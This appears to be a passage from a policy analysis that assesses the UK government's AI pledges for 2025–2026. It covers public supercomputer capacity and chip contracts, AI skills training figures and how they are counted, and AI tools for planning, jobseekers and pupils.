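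The supercomputer's £750 million may not have been new money. The machine belongs to the AI Research Resource, which already had over £1 billion to spend by 2030, and neither the plan nor the press release identifies a separate budget. The government had also set aside up to £250 million to rent cloud capacity for the Research Resource, which brings the total to exactly £1 billion. That could be a coincidence, but it is hard to see how the government would reach its 2030 target without a machine like this, and the simplest explanation is that Starmer announced money from the 2025 pledge on stage a second time.

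### Company pledges are separate

Companies made the larger pledges on 8 June 2026. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, promised up to £2 billion over five years for computing projects with Cambridge and Imperial College and for stakes in British start-ups. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, pledged about £1.7 billion for three new installations of Nvidia hardware, according to *AMD, Nebius and Starmer pour billions into UK AI at LTW* (Dina, 2026).

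Nebius and AMD are investing private money, and the capacity it funds won't count towards the 420 exaFLOPS unless the government rents or buys some of it. Nebius will sell its computing power to any paying customer. AMD is also a government supplier, because its chips are in the expansion of the Cambridge site that DSIT announced in January 2026. Both companies may well build everything they have promised, but the government can't be held accountable if they don't.

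### What was running by December 2026

Isambard-AI officially opened in July 2025, and a third machine, Zenith, has since joined Dawn at Cambridge. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance* (2026) promised an upgrade that would raise Cambridge's capacity sixfold by spring, and Zenith is probably the result. The department put in £16 million, alongside money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder.

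The UK has made little progress towards the target so far. An unofficial map, *UK public-sector AI compute*, counts 22 of the 420 AI exaFLOPS, but leaves out Zenith. If the sixfold increase applies to Dawn's single exaFLOP, the total is about 27, or 6% of the target, with four years left. The low total is less worrying because the plan always relied on large purchases near the end, but the success of the 2025 pledge therefore depends heavily on one supercomputer arriving on time in 2030.

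The computers already built seem to work well. London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the Research Resource for the government, called the speed of its construction "remarkable". Salmon reports that researchers at 43 universities had used it for 414 projects, and that about two-fifths of users said it had led to new products, services or innovations. The machines had enough capacity during the period studied, but the consultants saw signs of strain as the government's Sovereign AI fund gave more computing time to start-ups. Other countries are also building supercomputers, and in the year to November 2026 Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

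The roadmap promised Edinburgh's new supercomputer for 2027, but EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, now expects to start the service in early 2028. It opened the tender at the end of July 2026 and expects to name a supplier in early 2027. Its director, Mark Parsons, said it was disappointing that Britain had not moved more quickly. He was blunter about UKRI, which he said had "inexplicably" decided to close ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer, more than 12 months before its replacement arrives. The roadmap had promised funding to prevent such a gap.

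Burnham's government has continued the programme. The Edinburgh tender opened in his second week in office, and Narayan went there in September to sign the steel beam that completed the building's frame, as EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) describes.

The chip purchase also went ahead. The government had promised in its hardware plan to award the contracts in summer 2026, and ministers announced them on 6 December. Three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, share £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Reynolds presented the deal as part of reindustrialising Britain and said it would create more than 450 jobs. The government's Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in the summer and in Fractile in November, so the government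 is now both a shareholder and a customer of these two firms. That gives it a reason to want their chips to pass the test, which makes independent checks of the results more important.

### Too small, too power-hungry, too American

Public compute is much smaller than private compute. The large American cloud companies committed over $300 billion to computing infrastructure in 2025. Starmer's £1 billion, spread over five years, is less than half of one per cent of that. Nscale alone promised almost twice as many chips as Isambard-AI has, and they would be newer.

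In its roadmap, the UK government concedes that public machines will provide only a small share of the country's computing capacity. They are for researchers and young companies that can't afford commercial prices, and for bodies such as AISI, which gets a guaranteed allocation. This is a good justification for their small share as long as ministers don't describe the machines as the engine of the national economy, as Starmer more or less did in 2025.

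A twentyfold increase may be too little even for researchers. Technopolis, another consultancy working for the government, expects demand for AI compute to rise about thirtyfold, from between 33 and 40 billion chip-hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Its starting figure is hard to believe, because 33 billion hours a year would keep nearly four million Nvidia H100 chips running constantly. Isambard-AI could supply just over 0.1% of that, yet Technopolis also estimates that national facilities meet about 15% of demand. The 15% draws on a survey that probably over-represents existing users of those facilities, so it can't be a share of the same total. The forecast is better evidence that demand is growing quickly than of how large it is.

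Electricity supply also limits computing power. The Edinburgh machine will have 24 megawatts available, about 14 times the average consumption of Edinburgh Airport. The government forecasts that the UK will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, three times what existed in 2025. To help meet this need, it is setting up AI Growth Zones, where developers get help with planning permission and grid connections and, in some places, cheaper power. It had named five by January 2026 and credits them with £28.2 billion of investment, nearly all of which companies have yet to spend. It also points to small nuclear reactors planned for north Wales, but these will not produce electricity before the 2030s.

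The argument over sovereign compute is partly about what "sovereign" means. In the weaker sense, a computer is sovereign if it is in Britain, where the government can decide who uses it and foreign courts can't easily reach the data. Isambard-AI in Bristol is sovereign in this sense. In the stronger sense, Britain would also have to control the supply of chips. Neither Isambard-AI nor the latest Cambridge expansion meets that standard, because Nvidia designed the chips in the first and AMD those in the second, and the United States could restrict exports of either. The roadmap blurs the two senses when it says that Growth Zones will ensure Britain is "not reliant on overseas providers", since overseas companies will own many of the data centres and make most of the equipment in them.

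The UK government's hardware plan more candidly rules out trying to replicate every part of the global supply chain. It aims to make Britain strong enough in a few areas, above all chip design, that other countries need it in return. Buying from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai is a reasonable start, but £146.8 million is a small part of the programme, and chips designed in Britain may still be made elsewhere. The plan says that the most advanced chip factories are concentrated in a few places and that small firms struggle to get access to them.

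## Pledges on training and on AI in public services

When Theresa May opened the conference in 2019, she promised 2,500 places on university conversion courses in AI and data, with 1,000 scholarships. In 2025, Starmer promised to train 7.5 million workers in AI, 3,000 times as many people. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a conversion course takes months to complete, while a worker can finish some of the courses in Starmer's scheme in under 20 minutes.

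### TechFirst

Starmer announced two training schemes on 9 June 2025. TechFirst is publicly funded, with £187 million in the press release and £185 million in the speech. The other, a partnership with 11 companies, came without a public budget.

TechFirst has four strands. The government called TechYouth the flagship and gave it £24 million to reach one million secondary pupils over three years, or £24 per pupil. TechGrad gets more than half the money, £96.8 million, for 1,000 undergraduate scholarships a year, 100 research master's places and 100 "elite" AI scholarships. TechExpert gets £48.4 million to give 500 doctoral students up to £10,000 each. Those awards would cost at most £5 million, so either the government will repeat them many times or most of the strand's money is for something that *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people* doesn't mention.

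The fourth strand, TechLocal, started with £18 million of seed funding to help small firms develop products and adopt AI. By January 2026 its funding had risen to £27 million, and its purpose had changed to filling or creating up to 1,000 tech jobs and paying for new AI degrees and graduate traineeships. The total for TechFirst was still £187 million, so the extra £9 million probably came from the other strands.

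In June 2026 the government added a target for 40% of the million pupils to be in the most disadvantaged schools. Burnham's government has kept the scheme, opened it to every secondary school and now aims to reach the million by 2028, which DCMS's *10,000 young people to get foot in the door* (2026) describes as a year earlier than planned. But three years from Starmer's announcement also ends in 2028, so the scheme is early only if the three years are counted from 2026.

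Pupils can get workshops, careers talks, tech clubs, competitions between schools and an online learning platform. If one careers talk counts as reaching a pupil, the target of one million pupils is not hard to meet. Employers have offered 10,000 work placements over the next three years, which would probably do more for each pupil who gets one but would cover only 1% of the million.

### The 11 companies and Nvidia

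The members of the partnership were Accenture, Amazon, Barclays, BT, Google, IBM, Intuit, Microsoft, Sage, Salesforce and SAS. They promised to make training materials free to businesses of any size for five years. SAS, which sells data-analysis software, also offered access to its AI experts. The courses were to teach people to use chatbots and similar tools at work, with some versions written for industries such as healthcare and manufacturing.

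Nvidia was not one of the 11, although the press release listed it beside Google and Microsoft as a backer of the skills drive. Its two agreements with the government covered university research into communications networks and training for people who build AI systems, whereas the 7.5 million were people who would use them. Nvidia also planned to expand its AI lab in Bristol.

### What counts as "trained"

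The government set no standard for the training when it announced the partnership. One arrived on 28 January 2026, in Skills England's *AI foundation skills for work benchmark* (2026). Skills England, the government's skills body, listed six things a worker should be able to do:

- write clear instructions for an AI tool
- use AI for routine tasks
- use simple software that automates work
- adjust a tool's settings to get better results
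- understand the risks
- analyse information with AI, which includes checking its output for errors

Anyone who completes an approved course covering all six gets a virtual badge. The benchmark requires no exam. techUK counted 14 approved courses, all made by industry, on the AI Skills Hub, a government website that lists training from many providers.

The list is sensible, and a company selling AI might be tempted to skip the last two items. But the official count of people trained doesn't depend on it. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* (2026), an explainer published the same day, reported 1,001,147 completed courses since June 2025, nearly all of which must have predated the benchmark. The figure covers everything from introductory lessons to advanced training for machine-learning engineers, including courses that the 11 companies gave their own employees and courses from One Big Thing,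 a government training initiative.

The companies compile the figures themselves and send them to the government. A note to the UK government's *Free AI training for all* describes them as "self-reported". The explainer gives no breakdown by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the million courses lasted 20 minutes and how many took weeks.

It is also unclear how much of this training happened because of the partnership. The count includes all the AI courses the companies delivered, without separating out those they would have run anyway. Microsoft said on the day of the 2025 launch that it was already training a million people that year. By January it claimed to have trained more than 1.5 million people in Britain, about 50% more than all 11 companies had reported for the partnership. The two figures probably cover different periods, but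 a scheme that counts existing programmes of that size will make fast progress whatever the government does.

### The 1.7 million

At the 2026 conference Starmer repeated his target of training 7.5 million workers and said that "1.7 million workers have already received that training". That would be 23% of the target after a year, leaving 5.8 million to train, or about 1.3 million a year to the end of 2030.

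The figure was wrong, or at least wrongly described. On the same day, at the Science Museum, the Technology Secretary said 1.7 million courses had been delivered by April (Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*). One person can take several courses. If the average learner took two, the companies would have trained 850,000 people, and Starmer's 23% would fall to 11%.

Three days before the speech, DSIT answered an MP's written question about how many individuals had taken courses through the AI Skills Hub, how many courses it had delivered, and how the department tracked both. The answer repeated the January figure of a million courses and added that 65,965 learners had registered on the Hub by 24 April, but it didn't explain the method or say how many of those learners had taken a course. Even if each learner had finished five courses, they would account for less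 than a fifth of the 1.7 million, so most of the counted training must have taken place on the companies' own sites or inside the companies.

Starmer also used an old target. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost explainer* (2026) confirms that the target was raised to 10 million in January, when the NHS, the Local Government Association and several business groups joined. The change seems to have come late, because PwC UK (2026) still gave the target as 7.5 million when it announced that day that it would help deliver the programme. The 1.7 million is 17% of the new target, which leaves 8.3 million, or about 1.8 million a year to the end of 2030.

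The target is achievable if measured in courses, since the companies reported about 700,000 between January and April, well above the pace required. Nobody outside the government can say whether it is achievable in terms of people, and perhaps nobody inside it can either. The programme was still running in December, when the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) presented a new package of offers as building on it.

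### Are the courses any good?

The government launched a similar scheme in 2020, the "skills toolkit", a website that pointed people to free online courses during the pandemic. The trade newspaper FE Week found that the toolkit's published figures counted web hits as registrations and some courses as complete after a user had viewed the material for three minutes. The statistics regulator raised concerns, the Department for Education paused publication of the figures, and the site closed after two years. Patel (2026) recounted this history in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'* when the Hub was relaunched in January.

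Patel also checked the Hub's catalogue of more than 590 courses and found that about 60% had a fee, although the government had promoted the site as free training for all. Only four of the 137 courses from Microsoft, Google and Amazon had a fee, so most of the paid courses came from other providers. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, feared that the Hub could become "a marketing tool for selling high-cost courses". She also found it hard to navigate and couldn't see how its courses related to the national standards for digital skills.

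Other critics were harsher. Tech Policy Press's *The real cost of the UK's free AI training for all* repeated reports that some listed courses did not exist and that others got British intellectual property law wrong. It put the cost of the Hub at perhaps £4.1 million but noted that the exact sum was unknown. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly used the same figure without the caveat and complained that there seemed to be no quality control. That complaint is unfair to the 14 approved courses but may well be true of the hundreds of others.

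The free courses come mainly from companies that want customers. One of the Hub's beginner courses teaches people to use Gemini, Google's AI model, in Google's office software. A worker can learn something useful from it, but is unlikely to be told when a rival product would be better or when a task doesn't need AI.

Vendors have also shaped the economic argument for the training. Smith (2026), in *AI Skills Boost*, made Skills England's case by claiming that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. Google had used the same figure, from its own research, when it joined the partnership. DSIT estimates between £55 billion and £140 billion for 2030, and calls that range highly uncertain. For the training itself, DSIT arrived at over £7.5 billion a year by assuming that each of 10 million workers would become 1% more productive, an assumption not based on any evaluation of the courses.

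The government said it had checked a selection of the courses against the benchmark. When it expanded the programme in January, Smith, who chairs Skills England, said the agency had worked quickly with technology firms to make sure the selected courses had the quality employers need, and that the badges would give learners proper recognition. DSIT in effect conceded that the website had shortcomings by inviting bids for a single new platform to replace the two existing ones. In its *Invitation to Tender*, DSIT asks for self-assessment tools and personalised learning routes.

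*Turning our AI skills ambition into action* (2025), published by the industry group techUK on the day of the 2025 launch, argued that the focus should move from basic digital skills to advanced qualifications that workers could build up over time. It also called the 2020 toolkit "successful", which is generous given the toolkit's history. The government has tried more intensive training on a much smaller scale. In November 2026 it gave just over £800,000 to four projects in Barnsley, the Yorkshire town it uses as a test site for AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026). One project will help 140 people at six manufacturing, engineering and construction firms to use AI for quotes, tenders and safety paperwork. This looks like better training than a 20-minute course, but the government would need many more such projects to reach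 10 million people.

### Planning records, jobseekers and pupils

The prime minister's speeches also promised AI tools that the government would use or provide itself. In 2025 the main example was Extract, which government staff built to turn old planning documents, some of them handwritten, into digital records. Starmer said councils in Exeter, Westminster, and Nuneaton and Bedworth were testing it. He said it could process 100 records a day, compared with the usual five.

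He also said the work took "seconds". In a working day of seven and a half hours, 100 records means one every four and a half minutes, so the daily figure probably includes time for people to prepare and check the documents. That is still much faster than an hour and a half each. Starmer gave no error rate, which matters because a misread boundary could affect what someone may build on their land.

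Starmer also claimed that Extract would speed up planning decisions. Digital records should help, since officers can search them, but a decision also depends on consultation, negotiation and the number of planners a council employs. A year later he told the conference that AI was already "speeding up planning decisions". He didn't name Extract, give a figure or report on the trials he had praised.

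In his 2026 speech, Starmer instead announced two new tools, one of them an AI assistant to help people out of work find jobs and write CVs. The government called it a "job centre in your pocket" and planned to try it for three months, according to SME Web, though Starmer did not mention a trial in the speech. CIPD, the professional body for human resources, warned that face-to-face support was still essential for people furthest from work, and that employers would need to trust how the tool matched candidates to jobs.

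The three-month period following the speech ended in September, after Starmer had left. The government had separately planned to launch a combined jobs and careers service in England in October, which would base job searches on a person's skills, according to the UK government's *Jobs and careers service*. In Barnsley, jobcentres were due to start referring people in September to a course on using AI to look for work. The Cabinet Office's *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work* (2026) describes the course as for people already comfortable with everyday technology. Most of the jobseekers CIPD was worried about are not in that group.

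The other tool was an AI tutor, which Starmer promised to 450,000 pupils who get free school meals, to help them catch up with better-off classmates. More than two million pupils in England are eligible for the meals, and he didn't specify which of them would get the tutor or cite any evidence from a trial. In 2025 he had talked about AI helping teachers to personalise lessons, which leaves a teacher in charge of what the child sees. A tutor that pupils use directly has to be right more often and hold the attention of a child who may have fallen behind for reasons that have little to do with a lack of explanations.

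### Answers to fears about jobs

Training was also the government's main answer to people who fear that AI will take their work. In 2025 Starmer had called such fears the biggest obstacle to adoption. In June 2026 Kendall conceded at the first AI Adoption Summit, held on the opening day of London Tech Week, that some jobs were at risk. She also said that only one in ten young people expected society to share AI's benefits fairly.

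More than £200 million was announced alongside the summit, mostly to encourage businesses to use AI. Kendall expanded a scheme that matches British companies with British AI suppliers to £100 million, and gave each AI Growth Zone £5 million for local firms and training. Less money was aimed directly at worried workers. An alliance of unions and employers got an initial £20 million to study how entry-level jobs are changing and how to redesign them. School leavers in the North West with few qualifications were offered free summer courses in AI, with a guaranteed apprenticeship for those who finished.

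The government also set up an AI Economics Institute, a joint unit of the Treasury and DSIT, to measure AI's effects on productivity, jobs and incomes. Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, was to lead it, and businesses were to share their data, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* (2026). Its remit, set out in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), overlaps heavily with that of the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which Kendall had launched in January to analyse the same effects. Good data would help ministers see job losses early, but neither body has money or powers to help people who lose their jobs.
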